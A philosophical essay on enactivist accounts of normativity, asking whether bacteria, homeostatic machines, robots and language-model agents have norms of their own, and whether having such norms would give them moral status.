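Enactivists have also looked for norms between people. In *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, Mojica (2021) examines the enactive claim that biological, cognitive and social norms are continuous, and shifts the focus from self-maintenance towards the situations in which agents interact. *The Challenge of Normativity* cites her article for the idea that complex norms emerge when individuals overlap or contain one another.

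Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes both step left, then both step right, and keep blocking each other. For a few seconds their interaction keeps itself going, although both want to pass. Longer interactions can change the participants. Sepúlveda-Pedro explains that people who coordinate with each other may develop norms that neither could have developed alone, and that these norms can shape what each of them does afterwards.

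This helps account for the woman who hides strangers. If she belongs to a resistance group whose members rely on one another, and the group can continue only if she keeps taking the risk, then she acts on a norm that doesn't come from her body's survival. But a criminal gang that expects its members to hide a wanted murderer also has such a norm, and so do the gambler's friends when they phone to ask why he is late. Social norms add another thing that can persist, such as a group, but they don't show whether its persistence is good for the people involved.

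*Enactive psychiatry and social integration* questions whether we can judge a group by its respect for its members' autonomy. If social relations partly make people who they are, their autonomy may not provide an independent standard for deciding which social constraints harm them. Someone who grew up in a strict sect may sincerely endorse its rules because the sect formed her judgement.

According to *The Challenge of Normativity*, the psychologist Marek McGann (2024) emphasizes the "messiness" of living bodies and suggests that an organism is subject to several kinds of norm that never perfectly unite. This describes the gambler quite well, since his habit, his lungs in the smoky arcade and his marriage may all have different requirements, and nothing ensures that they agree.

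McGann's view does not treat whatever holds the gambler's life together as automatically good for him. It also gives no overall ranking, so one can say that another night at the machines is good for his habit and bad for his marriage, but not that it is bad for *him*. Some cases may have no overall answer, as when a woman has to choose between a career abroad and staying near her family. But most people think the gambler's case does have one, and they would think so even if he disagreed.

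### New ways of doing things right

Sepúlveda-Pedro proposes that norms develop as people act. His main example is jazz. A musician relies on familiar harmonies, well-known tunes and a personal style, but a good improvisation also breaks with some of them. A mistake sometimes becomes a new way of playing. A few new patterns enter a group's repertoire, and over the years they can add up to a new style, as when cool jazz grew out of bebop. He finds similar adjustments in solitary work, such as a goldsmith altering a technique because the metal responds unexpectedly.

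The earlier norms, which he calls "levels", following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, make the new ones possible without determining them. This partly explains where a positive norm could come from. In cool jazz, for example, nobody had to write the rules in advance and impose them on the musicians.

Merleau-Ponty also gives an example of a ranking that has nothing to do with survival. Each painting in a gallery has a distance from which it looks best, and a visitor who stands too close feels a tension and steps back. The skilled intentionality framework, a related approach that combines this idea with ecological psychology, describes skilled action in general as movement towards such an optimum. Tailors, for example, feel dissatisfied with a badly hanging sleeve and adjust it.

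So some norms clearly rank states in which a person is equally safe. Barrett asks how such norms could be the organism's own. In the framework, the tailor's standard comes from the practices of a community. Sepúlveda-Pedro replies that this leaves out how individuals change those practices by taking part in them. That seems right, since the tailor learned the standard from others but may later improve it.

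But norms can develop without improving. The gambler's norms develop too, as he comes to need larger bets to get the same thrill and invents new rituals for choosing a machine. Sepúlveda-Pedro writes that some new musical patterns are "successful" and may become habitual. If success means that musicians keep using a pattern, persistence is again the only standard, and a cliché succeeds as well as anything Miles Davis played. If it means that the pattern is good music, the theory needs to explain what makes it good.

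### Staying able to change

A more radical proposal drops the assumption that an organism's basic task is to stay the same. It draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), who thought philosophers should explain how individuals come into being rather than start with finished ones. Di Paolo took up his ideas in papers from 2021 and 2023.

Simondon's central concept is metastability. A metastable system may look stable, but it contains tensions that a small disturbance can release. A supersaturated solution, for example, holds more dissolved material than it normally could, and a speck of dust can make it crystallize. García (2023), in *Affectivity in mental disorders*, argues that living things stay metastable by continually renewing their capacity to change, and that for them a stable equilibrium means death. García and Arandia (2022), in *Enactive and simondonian reflections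 on mental disorders*, had already applied the same concepts to psychiatry.

For García, health is the ability to stay flexible and coherent while regulating one's dealings with one's surroundings, which may include changing them, rather than closeness to an ideal balance or fit with those surroundings. This differs from merely adding a self or a group, because by this standard one person can be healthier than another even when both are equally safe at present.

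*Dynamic Approaches* explains that Canguilhem similarly understood health as a margin of tolerance to change. Two men might be sitting in armchairs, both comfortable and with normal readings on every instrument. One could run for a bus, miss a night's sleep or catch flu and recover, while the other's heart would fail if he climbed two flights of stairs. Canguilhem's view implies that the first man is healthier even while both sit still.

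It also explains what is wrong with the gambler's routine, even though the routine runs smoothly and costs him no more than he can afford. His life is coherent, but he can no longer spend an evening in any other way, and he would have nothing to fall back on if the arcade closed.

The proposal still leaves open why flexibility is good. Perhaps it is good because an organism that can adjust will survive more changes in its circumstances. If so, flexibility allows an enactivist to rank viable states, but only by how they affect survival, so it can't explain the old dog's last game.

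García's claim that complete stability means death doesn't establish that change is good in itself, since a life can be quite settled without being completely stable. A monk who has kept the same hours for forty years is less flexible than a man who changes his job, city and friends every few months, but the monk isn't obviously worse off. García would say that the restless man may lack coherence. But then her standard has two parts, and it gives no way to decide how much coherence is worth giving up for more flexibility.

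Simondon's own examples do not provide a direction either. When a solution crystallizes, a new structure forms, but nobody thinks the crystal is better than the liquid. *The Challenge of Normativity* considers this line of work promising because it seems to call for norms of novelty and transformation, but adds that these norms have not yet been defined.

### As far from death as possible

The same paper mentions another possible solution, which it attributes to a 2025 article by García and Barandiaran. A model could maximize variables related to viability instead of only keeping them within limits. The norm would then be to get as far from danger as possible.

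Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell shows how this could work. Let *M* be how much of the self-producing substance A a settled cell could suddenly lose before reaching its tipping point. It follows from their equation that

$$M=\frac{6}{k_b}\sqrt{\frac{k_f^2[F]^2}{4}-\frac{2k_bk_d}{3}}$$

With their constants, *M* is about 5.8 when food is at 1.4 and about 11.2 when food is at 2. Both cells are viable, but the second could survive a much greater loss. *M* therefore ranks states that are equal in the normative field.

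If death is bad for a cell, then so is a higher risk of death. A larger margin usually lowers that risk, so it is usually better for the cell even if all the cell has to do is stay alive. The cell is always in the position of a student before an exam she only needs to pass. Once the results are out, she will gain nothing from having scored 90 rather than 60, but she has good reason to prepare for a 90 because she doesn't know what the questions will be.

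This is the neatest reply to Barrett. It ranks viable states, and the ranking comes from the same organization that determines what the cell needs, so no outsider has to supply it. In this model, the ranking also implies that more food is always better for the cell, because *M* keeps growing as food increases. In Egbert's later version, where a cell bursts if it accumulates too much A, the safest level would be intermediate.

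But the safest life is often not the one that flourishes most, and a standard that favours safety would count against much of what makes lives worth living. It implies that the old dog should stay in its kennel and the woman should turn the strangers away. It also implies that the gambler, who is rich and healthy, has little to worry about. Applying the standard to his habits instead of his body gives a worse result, because the web of habits furthest from collapse may be the one that traps him most.

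Maximizing some other physical quantity fails as a standard of what is good for living things. *Irruption Theory* suggests that enactivism may need a principle akin to maximum entropy production, the hypothesis that researchers applied to the foraging beads. Such a principle might explain why living things keep changing, but a child with a fever gives off more heat than a healthy one and is not better off for it.

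In *Varieties of normativity and mental health*, García Otero (2025) does not rely on viability alone. She argues that relations between people help to constitute a mental condition, and that people negotiate its status with one another. The gambler, his wife and his doctor might thus work out together whether he has a disorder. This seems sensible in a clinic, and it gives the gambler a say, but it also means that people's judgements help to set the standard. If those judgements also determined what is good for him, the value would no longer come from his organization alone, which is the difficulty Barrett predicted for positive norms.

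### Enjoyment

The simplest explanation of the old dog's good afternoon is that the dog enjoys the game. *The Challenge of Normativity* similarly says that a person's movement can be better simply because it feels good. Enjoyment can make one of two equally safe states better than the other, and can even make a riskier state better than a safer one. Nobody outside the dog has to supply that enjoyment. Barrett's dilemma therefore seems to depend on assuming that an organism has no source of value of its own apart from its need to persist.

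The gambler may enjoy every evening at the machines, so enjoyment alone doesn't settle his case. But it lets his friends appeal to something besides his survival, such as the pleasures he has given up or the misery he feels when he can't play.

The problem for enactivists is that this explanation may apply to dogs but not to bacteria. García tries to avoid this by following the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti, who treats affectivity as a feature of all living beings and not as an extra ability that only some have. If "affectivity" includes felt pleasure, extending it to bacteria requires evidence that nobody has. If it means only that events affect each organism according to its own organization, bacteria have it, but it doesn't explain why a bacterium whose survival isn't at risk would be better off in one state than in another.

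## Machines that regulate their own states: do they have norms of their own?

A bacterium probably feels nothing, yet it keeps itself alive. Engineers have built many devices that keep some of their own states within limits and, as far as anyone knows, also feel nothing. For each device, we can ask who set the limits and what happens to the device when it goes outside them.

### Ashby's homeostat

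Ashby defined adaptive behaviour by essential variables and also built a machine to demonstrate such behaviour. His homeostat of 1948 had four connected units, each with a needle whose position affected the others. The connections did not change while every needle stayed within its limits. If an experimenter disturbed the machine and a needle went too far, a switch changed that unit's connections at random. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine came to rest only when it had reached a behaviour that kept the critical variable within its limits.

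A machine of this kind has two feedback loops. The first runs between the system and its surroundings. Di Paolo describes the second in his lecture slides. It runs from the essential variables to the settings that shape behaviour, and it operates only when those variables go out of bounds. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

Ashby did not think the homeostat wanted the stable setting it searched for, though someone watching it might. According to the British Library (2016), he took the machine to show how something that only seems purposeful can come about through randomness, and he viewed a species' adaptation to its environment in the same way.

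Ashby also chose the limits. If he had wired the switches to operate when a needle came near the centre, the machine would have settled with its needles at the edges and been no worse off. A homeostat that never finds a stable setting just keeps switching, so its "essential" variables are needed for the demonstration but not for the machine to exist.

### The robot with swapped sensors

In 2000, Di Paolo built the same two loops into a simulated light-seeking robot, which recovered after he swapped its left and right sensors. People adapt in a similar way to goggles that distort their vision, although evolution can hardly have prepared them for this.

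In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) explain the recovery. Steering away from the light pushes the firing rates of a robot's neurons out of their target range. A rule then changes the connections into those neurons until the rates are back in range. By then, some of the robots are approaching the light again.

Nothing guarantees that last step. Froese and Ziemke say it works because artificial evolution happened to tie stable firing to approaching the light. Another robot might evolve whose neurons return to their stable range while it wanders in the dark. They call the link between the robot's internal stability and its success "largely arbitrary". They think researchers can improve this link but never fully remove the problem.

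Di Paolo's robot can satisfy its internal norm by rearranging its connections, without doing what the norm was for. A starving cell may slow its chemistry for a while, but it can't rearrange itself so that it no longer needs food.

### Two principles for an enactive machine

Froese and Ziemke asked what a machine would need to have goals of its own. They discuss an imaginary robot, proposed by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. Bourgine and Stewart count the robot as cognitive if it uses its sensations to trigger actions that satisfy this constraint. But if the experimenter added a rule that it must also stay on the left half of the table, the robot would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, even though crossing makes no difference to the robot.

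The edge of the table is a better candidate for a real norm, since a fall might smash the robot, but a fall might also smash a vase, which has no norms of its own. Froese and Ziemke instead distinguish living things from machines on the grounds that a robot remains the same system when it is switched off, whereas a living being that stops operating is no longer a living being.

Froese and Ziemke propose two design principles for enactive systems. The first is that the system "must be capable of generating its own systemic identity at some level of ...". The second is that it must actively regulate how it interacts with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, meaning a limit on the states in which it can continue. Di Paolo's robot doesn't meet the first principle, and it meets only a weak version of the second because its constraint came from outside.

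They call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI because it rules out the two most popular ways of making autonomous robots. An engineer can't design the agent directly, because its identity would then be her work. Artificial evolution doesn't help either, because it needs individuals to score and select, and a designer has to specify at least roughly what counts as an individual. The engineer would instead have to set up conditions in which an agent forms itself.

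A machine that maintained its whole organization would be sturdier than an ordinary regulator because it could also repair its own repair mechanism. An ordinary regulator protects certain variables but not the mechanism that regulates them. The homeostat, for example, can change its connections but can't mend a burnt-out switch. In 2009, Froese and Ziemke reported that nobody had artificially created a system that met both principles.

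The first principle may be too strict about designers. Suppose a geneticist alters a bacterium so that it can't live without a nutrient found only in her laboratory. She chose the requirement, but the bacterium will still starve without the nutrient. If a person set a machine's limits, that is a reason to doubt that the limits matter to the machine, but it doesn't prove that they don't. What happens when the machine crosses them is more important.

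### Reward for getting closer to a set point

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that animals derive reward from the needs of their bodies. Their theory starts with a measure of need, called drive:

$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}}$$

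Here $H_t$ is the animal's internal state at time $t$, made up of $N$ variables such as temperature and blood sugar. The current value of each variable is $h_{i,t}$, and $h_i^*$ is its set point, the ideal value. The constants $m$ and $n$ determine how steeply drive rises as the variables move away from their set points. If an outcome changes the internal state by $K_t$, its reward is the amount by which it reduces drive:

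$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

The theory explains how an animal can learn to act before anything has gone wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals were given a distinctive cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent that received reward according to the formula learned to do the same.

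With a single variable, $n=4$ and $m=2$ make drive the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose a machine has a variable with a set point of 10, and the variable moves from 6 to 8. Drive falls from 16 to 4, so the machine receives a reward of 12. The designer then changes the set point to 2 and leaves everything else alone:

| Set point | Drive at 6 | Drive at 8 | Reward for moving from 6 to 8 |
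|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | −20 |

The same change in the same machine now counts as a failure instead of a success, and a learning algorithm will train the machine to avoid what it used to pursue. Yet the machine exists equally well at 6 and at 8 under either set point, so its continued existence gives no reason to prefer one number over the other.

An animal's set point, unlike the machine's, can be mistaken. If a disease lowered a rat's set point for blood sugar far below what its body can tolerate, the rat would, on this theory, earn reward by starving its own tissues. The new set point would be a mistake because the rat's body needs sugar whatever its brain rewards. The machine has no need that could make its set point a mistake. A reward signal can therefore track a norm that already exists, but deriving the signal from an internal variable doesn't create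 one.

Even a correct set point is not enough to keep an animal safe. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes its rewards also minimizes its deviations from the set point, provided it gives less weight to later rewards and deviations. Without this discounting, the total reward depends only on where the animal starts and ends. With a set point of 10, moving directly from 6 to 10 gives a reward of 16. Dropping from 6 to 1 gives a reward of −65, and climbing from 1 to 10 gives 81, so the detour also totals 16. The total would be the same even if the animal would die at 2, so the theory has to take that danger from the animal's biology.

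### A body that can come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) complain that researchers treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" They propose that an intelligent machine should have a goal of its own that comes before all others, which is to preserve itself. They suggest building such machines using soft robotics, which replaces rigid materials with flexible ones. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, such a machine could sense threats to its existence and would then have to develop feelings to guide it away from danger.

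Man and Damasio are more cautious, saying that such machines *might* acquire something akin to feelings under certain conditions. Their proposal improves on a bare set point in one respect, because a robot that tears its skin on a nail is physically damaged and hasn't just departed from a value its designer chose. But a bicycle tyre can also tear. The proposal makes a machine vulnerable but not necessarily precarious, since a soft robot in a cupboard stays intact without doing anything.

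Three years later they tried a version of the idea in software. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) first criticize earlier "homeostatic" robots, including Di Paolo's. They object that designers programmed these systems to keep arbitrary values in range, and that the systems' actions never impaired their own functioning.

Their alternative is a neural network that learns to recognize handwritten digits and whose ability to learn depends on those digits. The digits 5 to 9 raise its learning rate (how much it changes after each example), and 0 to 4 lower it. At regular intervals, the network identifies a digit and either "ingests" it, accepting the effect, or rejects it. To decide, it simulates a version of itself with the altered learning rate and checks whether that version would do better on recent examples. A misread digit can therefore lead to a bad choice of learning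 rate, which makes the network worse at reading later digits.

The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of pairs of digits, so that images of zeros might suddenly be labelled as nines. With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate. With a swap every 100 digits, the constant network's accuracy fell to near chance, while the vulnerable network kept learning. Man and colleagues tested only two sets of images and did not compare their method with standard techniques for adjusting the learning rate, so its usefulness is hard to judge. Still, the experiment shows that exposing a learner to its own mistakes can help when conditions change.

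Does the network have a norm of its own? Man and colleagues write that the object is "simply to keep playing the game", but no digit can end the game. If the learning rate dropped to zero, the network would stop improving but otherwise stay the same. The researchers also decided which digits would help and supplied the labels that determine whether an answer is right. The network's later performance does depend on its earlier choices, as was arguably true of Di Paolo's robot, but the network's existence does not.

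### Language models and the agents built on them

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual word and slightly changes the model's parameters to reduce the error. Further training adjusts the parameters to suit ratings from people, or from another model that follows principles people wrote. The parameters then stay fixed while the model is in use, even if it gives a terrible answer.

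In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judge language models by the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped formulate in 2009. They conclude that a language model is not an individual in the required sense, because its own activity neither produces it nor even directly affects it, and that it generates no norms or goals of its own. It also partly fails the condition of being an active source of its interactions, since it starts only when prompted. They call it a "library-that-talks". Its tasks get their structure from human purposes. For example, it can draft a letter of complaint without having a complaint itself.

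Barandiaran and Almendros base their verdict on the enactive account of agency, not on how well language models perform, so better models would not refute it. They accept that someone who defines the mind as the processing of representations will find it hard to deny that language models are agents. Such a person could reply that Barandiaran and Almendros have shown only that the models aren't alive.

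Another reply is based on agents built from language models. These systems may store notes, divide a task into steps, check their own results, use tools and work with other agents. An agent that reads its notes from yesterday and changes its plan is affected by its own activity. One that works for hours on a single instruction is a more active source of its interactions than a chatbot. So the reply has some force on two of the three conditions.

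Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that even with added memory and tools, such agents remain "ontologically stateless", which undermines the claim that they are the same agent over time. Barandiaran and Almendros compare an unaided model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can form no new memories and gets through the day with photographs and written instructions. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that Shelby differs from the model in his needs rather than his memory, because he would still be badly off without food. An agent with perfect notes and no such need would have continuity, but it would have no stake in continuing.

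*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that a language model can't evaluate whether its output succeeds unless someone supplies an outside signal, and it traces an organism's norms to its need to maintain itself. But it also argues that reinforcement learning captures an important part of normativity, because evaluation becomes part of the agent's continuing interaction with its surroundings. That is true of how the agent *follows* a norm, but the norm itself can still come from the designer. The machine with the movable set point evaluates every step it takes, yet its designer can reverse all those evaluations by changing one number.

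If language models have no norms of their own, the norms in a conversation with one must come from elsewhere, most obviously from the user. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) agrees that a person and a model can't make sense of things together in the full enactive sense, which requires two autonomous agents. The paper instead examines how the conversation affects the person, whose autonomy it may increase or reduce.

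### Can anyone build a precarious machine?

Some recent work tries to engineer the missing condition, precariousness. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes an "embodied mortal agent", which must have a body, take part in conversation and be precarious. The paper treats precariousness as a condition that engineers can build and inspect. Comparing existing systems, it classifies homeostatic agents as precarious, but not personal assistants that persist over time.

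An invented case shows what might be wrong with this. A software agent starts with 100 credits, spends one on each action and earns more by answering questions well. If it reaches zero, another program deletes it. Unlike the machine with the set point, the agent continues or ends depending on what it does. But nothing in the agent deteriorates on its own. If the programmer removed the line that deletes it, the agent could stay at zero credits indefinitely. It is like a vase that someone has promised to smash at noon unless a bell rings first, since the threat makes the vase's future uncertain but doesn't make being smashed bad for the vase.

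A robot that runs on food seems a more serious candidate. Chris Melhuish and his colleagues built EcoBot-II, which carries microbes that generate electricity by breaking down organic matter. When its power runs out, the robot stops until someone feeds it, so Froese and Ziemke say that its need for energy is still imposed from outside. They then imagine a successor that gathers all its own food. This robot would need power from the microbes to forage, and the microbes would need the food it gathered to survive, so foraging and energy production would both stop if the surroundings became too poor. They suggest that this loop of foraging and energy production might be autonomous, although the robot itself would still not be.

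This seems to me the strongest case for a precarious robot, because the loop would run down physically, without anyone having to stop it. But the loop doesn't make the robot's wheels or wires. After the microbes died, the robot would still be intact, and someone could restart it with a fresh supply. Only a way of behaving would have ended, and the example of the gambler at the slot machines has already shown that a way of behaving can sustain itself without being good for anyone.

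Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, are more hopeful about patterns of this kind. They discuss the enactive proposal to ground an artificial agent's values and norms in stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving. Engineers would find these much easier to build than a metabolism. The robot would then have the norms of its habits, but it would still be unclear whether those habits could be good or bad for anything else in the robot.

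*Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) reports experiments on both nerve cells cultured on an electronic chip and artificial neural networks. When a network could stop a stimulus by its own actions, it learned to do so. When it couldn't, it weakened the connections from the neurons that received the stimulus. The paper interprets the controllable neurons as "self" and the others as "non-self", and on this basis extends the idea of autopoiesis to networks. The cultured cells are certainly precarious, but they were already alive before the experiment. The artificial networks behaved similarly although nothing in them could die, so the avoidance doesn't seem to depend on precariousness.

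Chemists may be closer than roboticists to making something with norms of its own. Luisi's droplets make their own surface, whereas EcoBot-II makes none of its own parts. But Luisi and the philosopher Michel Bitbol, whose work Froese and Ziemke discuss, hold that minimal self-production isn't enough to produce the kind of interaction with the surroundings that cognition requires. A droplet would have as good a claim to norms as a bacterium if it made its own surface, would disperse if it stopped doing so, and steered towards what it needed.

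### Would simulated decay be enough?

Such a system would be far easier to program than to make in a dish, and in some respects programmers have succeeded. Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki extended the 1974 simulation of a self-producing loop by letting its membrane move. When the material the loop needs is more plentiful on one side, the membrane breaks and mends more often on the far side, so the loop creeps towards the supply, although nobody gave it that goal. Froese and Ziemke call it a minimal model of intrinsic teleology, though it cannot regulate its own movement.

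They also report that enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of an autonomous system could itself be autonomous. The question is whether precariousness in a computer model is real, as a game of chess on a computer is, or only simulated, like the rain in a model of a storm.

Enactive theory gives some support to the first answer. Maturana and Varela defined living systems by the relations among their parts, and Varela's definition of autonomy lets a system be a unity in whatever domain it exists. Within the simulation, the links do decay, and the loop disappears if its catalysts stop replacing them. The loop has no control over the decay rule, which the programmer chose, just as a bacterium has no control over the laws of chemistry.

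A programmer's ability to pause a simulation or restore it from a saved copy does not show that nothing can be at stake in it, because the same reasoning would apply to living things. Clinics freeze human embryos and thaw them years later, and a bacterium would still need food even if someone had a machine that could rebuild it after it starved.

A better answer is that a cell's own work keeps it from falling apart, while the computer keeps the simulated loop in existence. The links in the loop are records in the computer's memory, which the hardware preserves whether or not the loop repairs itself. They vanish only because the program deletes them, as the other program deleted the agent with no credits. Without the rule of decay, the loop would last indefinitely with no repairs. Enzymes in a cell decay without anyone having to delete them, and nobody can cancel that decay.

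I find this answer more convincing, but it poses a problem for enactivists. If the simulated loop has the right organization and still lacks norms, organization alone is not enough for norms, and the theory needs a further condition about matter and energy. Froese and Ziemke allow that such requirements may turn out to be just as crucial. They also point out that it is hard to say what counts as a process in a model that leaves out the physics of energy and heat.

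A material condition on norms would not restrict them to carbon chemistry. A robot that had to keep remaking its motors and casing from scrap, and that fell apart if it stopped, would be precarious in the same sense as a bacterium. For the robot, as for the bacterium, there would still be the question of why falling apart is bad for it.

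## From having norms to having moral status

If a bacterium has norms of its own, someone might conclude that people owe it something. They might then owe the same to a machine that kept itself going as a bacterium does. The argument for this conclusion has four steps:

1. The system sets norms for itself.
2. Things can therefore go well or badly for it.
3. It therefore has a good of its own.
4. Others must therefore take that good into account.

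### What each step needs

Step 1 relies on the claim that a system's organization can produce norms without an observer's help. Villalobos and Ward deny this, and Corti (2023) criticizes the same claim in *Organizational normativity and teleology*.

Even if the system has norms, step 2 doesn't follow, because something can fall short of a standard without being worse off. "Recieve" breaks a rule of English spelling, but that isn't bad for the word. An enactivist can avoid this problem by defining a norm as something that determines what is good or bad for the system. Step 2 then follows, but step 1 becomes harder to establish, because it now includes everything that Weber and Varela tried to prove by talking of self-affirmation.

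Step 3 needs a definite individual, because the same event can be bad for the gambler's habit and good for the gambler. A grove of aspens may consist of thousands of trunks growing from one root system. If a forester cuts down one trunk, she has either killed a whole tree or only trimmed a larger one. The test of operational closure may not settle which, since the trunk and the grove both arguably pass it.

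Step 4 needs something different, a moral premise. Suppose that damp is good for the mould on a bathroom wall and bleach is bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. A woman with a bottle of bleach can accept this and still ask why it should stop her. More biology won't answer her, because it would only describe in greater detail what is good for the mould. An answer would need a premise such as that people should give some weight to the good of anything that has one.

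The same is true of people. The fact that fire hurts a man doesn't logically entail that others ought not to burn him. But nearly everyone accepts that another person's pain is a reason not to cause it. So the argument's need for a moral premise is no objection to it, though it is difficult to find a believable premise that covers mould.

### Jonas and Taylor

Hans Jonas tried to supply such a premise in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought living things show that there are purposes in nature, and that having purposes is in itself better than having none. Human beings can understand this and are powerful enough to destroy life, so he thought they were responsible for protecting it. His model is the responsibility adults have for a newborn baby, whose need for care obliges anyone who could help to do so.

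The example is powerful because hardly anyone who found an abandoned baby would need an argument for helping it. But a baby can feel cold and hunger. A dish of bacteria drying out on a laboratory bench is just as needy and just as dependent on whoever finds it, yet few people would feel obliged to add water. Need alone therefore doesn't explain the obligation to help the baby.

Jonas's general claim is also a value judgement, which someone can reject while accepting that bacteria have purposes. It concerns absolute value, since it implies that the world is better because it contains beings with purposes. The claim therefore gives people a reason to stop life from dying out, and Jonas's main conclusion was that they must not put the future of humanity at risk. But it gives them little reason to spare a particular bacterium, because replacing it with another would leave the world no worse.

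The American philosopher Paul Taylor was more concerned with individuals. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he described every organism as a centre of life "pursuing its own good in its own unique way", a phrase Moosavi quotes in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. Taylor didn't think duties follow from this alone. He added an outlook on nature in which humans belong to the community of life on the same terms as other species, all species depend on one another, and humans are not inherently superior. He thought anyone who accepted this outlook would see respect for all living things as the only fitting attitude.

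Most of the outlook is fairly easy to accept, but the denial of human superiority is ambiguous. If it means that people have no greater moral worth than mould, it already assumes the conclusion that mould has moral worth. If it means only that people are not better than other species at everything, then someone who thinks mould has no moral status can accept it.

### The reply from feeling

Many philosophers, including Peter Singer, hold that only beings who can feel have moral status. Moosavi explains that these "sentientists" usually reject step 3. In their view, a thing that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests.

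Defenders of life-based ethics answer that something can be in an organism's interest even if the organism takes no interest in it. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it, and a maple needs light although it can't want any. A sentientist could reply that scurvy was bad for the sailors because it made them suffer and cut short lives they enjoyed, and that nothing similar is true of the maple. This reply explains how scurvy harmed the sailors, but it doesn't show that there is no other kind of harm.

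Sentientists do better to reject step 4. They can grant that drought is bad for the maple in the enactivists' sense, but deny that a good nobody experiences gives anyone else a reason to act.

A well-known thought experiment seems to count against them. It gives some support to the idea that living nature is valuable, but much less to the idea that each microbe has moral status. The last man on Earth is about to die, and he is deciding whether to wipe out all remaining non-sentient life. Many people feel that he would be wrong to destroy it, even though nobody will ever miss it. But many would also feel that he shouldn't burn the paintings in the Louvre, and a painting has no good of its own. Hardly anyone would object if he boiled one glass of pond water.

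### Basl's challenge

John Basl has argued that if an account implies that non-sentient organisms have a good of their own, it also implies that artifacts do. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, calls this kind of difficulty a problem of scope. It matters because most people would sooner deny that a mould has a good of its own than accept that a thermostat has one.

*The good of non-sentient entities* (Basl and Sandler, 2013) bases an organism's good on natural selection. A flower makes nectar in order to attract pollinators, because nectar spread among earlier flowers by attracting pollinators. The flower therefore has ends, and whatever serves those ends is good for it. But people also choose the parts of a thermostat for what those parts do. If selection gives the flower ends and a good of its own, design seems to give them to the thermostat too. Basl and Sandler accept this conclusion.

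Taylor tried to block it by arguing that a machine's goals are only "derivative", because they come from people's purposes, whereas a living thing's goals are its own. Moosavi reports two replies that Basl and Sandler make. If "derivative" means that the thing exists for someone else's use, then farm sheep have derivative goals, yet a broken leg is still bad for them. If it means that we can't explain the thing's goals without mentioning someone else's intentions, the same can be true of a child whose parents influence what she wants to become, yet her ambition is still her own.

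Both examples involve sentient beings, so it is easy to see why things matter to them, whatever their origin. The examples show that being made for a purpose doesn't rule out having a good of one's own, but not that a thermostat has one.

In his 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl argued that life-based ethics is mistaken. He imagined the last woman on Earth deciding whether to shut down or destroy her remaining machines, and judged that she had no obligation to spare them. He concluded that machines' interests carry no moral weight, and that a bacterium's interests carry none either because they are of the same kind. In 2014 he had given a different reason for not worrying about machines, which was that people's psychological interests always come before theirs.

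Moosavi objects that the last woman is free to destroy her machines either because their interests don't count or because they have none. If they have none, the case shows nothing about bacteria. An enactivist can explain why machines would have no interests.

### Does the enactive criterion escape the challenge?

Enactivists look at whether a system produces and maintains itself, not at how its parts were selected. A thermostat fails this test. A computer is a slightly harder case, because it speeds up its fan when it gets hot and isolates viruses. But it makes neither the fan nor the processor, and it stays intact when switched off. A bacterium designed by engineers would pass if it made its own enzymes and membrane.

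The philosopher Sune Holm took a similar approach in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (2012). He imagined Arto, an organism that engineers have created to sustain itself and reproduce. If interests come only from natural selection, Arto has none, even if it is an exact copy of a natural organism. Holm therefore based interests on the capacity for self-maintenance.

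In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl replies that Arto's design gives it interests, so there is no need to abandon selection. He adds that Holm's alternative has worse consequences, because if self-maintenance gives a system interests, it would be arbitrary to count only living systems. Holm acknowledged that he might have to include hurricanes and candle flames.

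Requiring adaptivity excludes the flame. The requirement isn't arbitrary, since a system that can't respond to its own decline does nothing to prevent it. But even if a list of conditions sorts the cases well, it doesn't explain why meeting them gives a system a good of its own.

Moosavi argues that no purely causal account can explain this. She borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau. A stick floating down a river catches against a rock, and the backwash that the stick creates holds it there. The stick keeps itself in place, but staying there isn't good for it. Enactivists can answer that the loop maintains only the stick's position, whereas a cell's loop maintains the cell's existence. This deals with the example but not the general argument. Nothing about how a thing lasts implies that lasting is good for it, unless we assume so from the start.

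She makes that assumption openly in her own proposal. Saying that a tree's roots are *for* absorbing water assumes that something benefits. A car benefits the people who use it. Without them, the car would still move and make noise, but nothing would make moving its function and noise a side effect. But a tree's roots would still have a function in a world without people, so the tree itself must be what benefits.

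This neatly separates organisms from artifacts and counts synthetic organisms as organisms. But Moosavi admits the argument only brings out what people are already committed to when they talk about functions. Maturana and Varela would have refused that commitment because they thought an observer adds the function, so the argument won't persuade anyone who shares their doubts.

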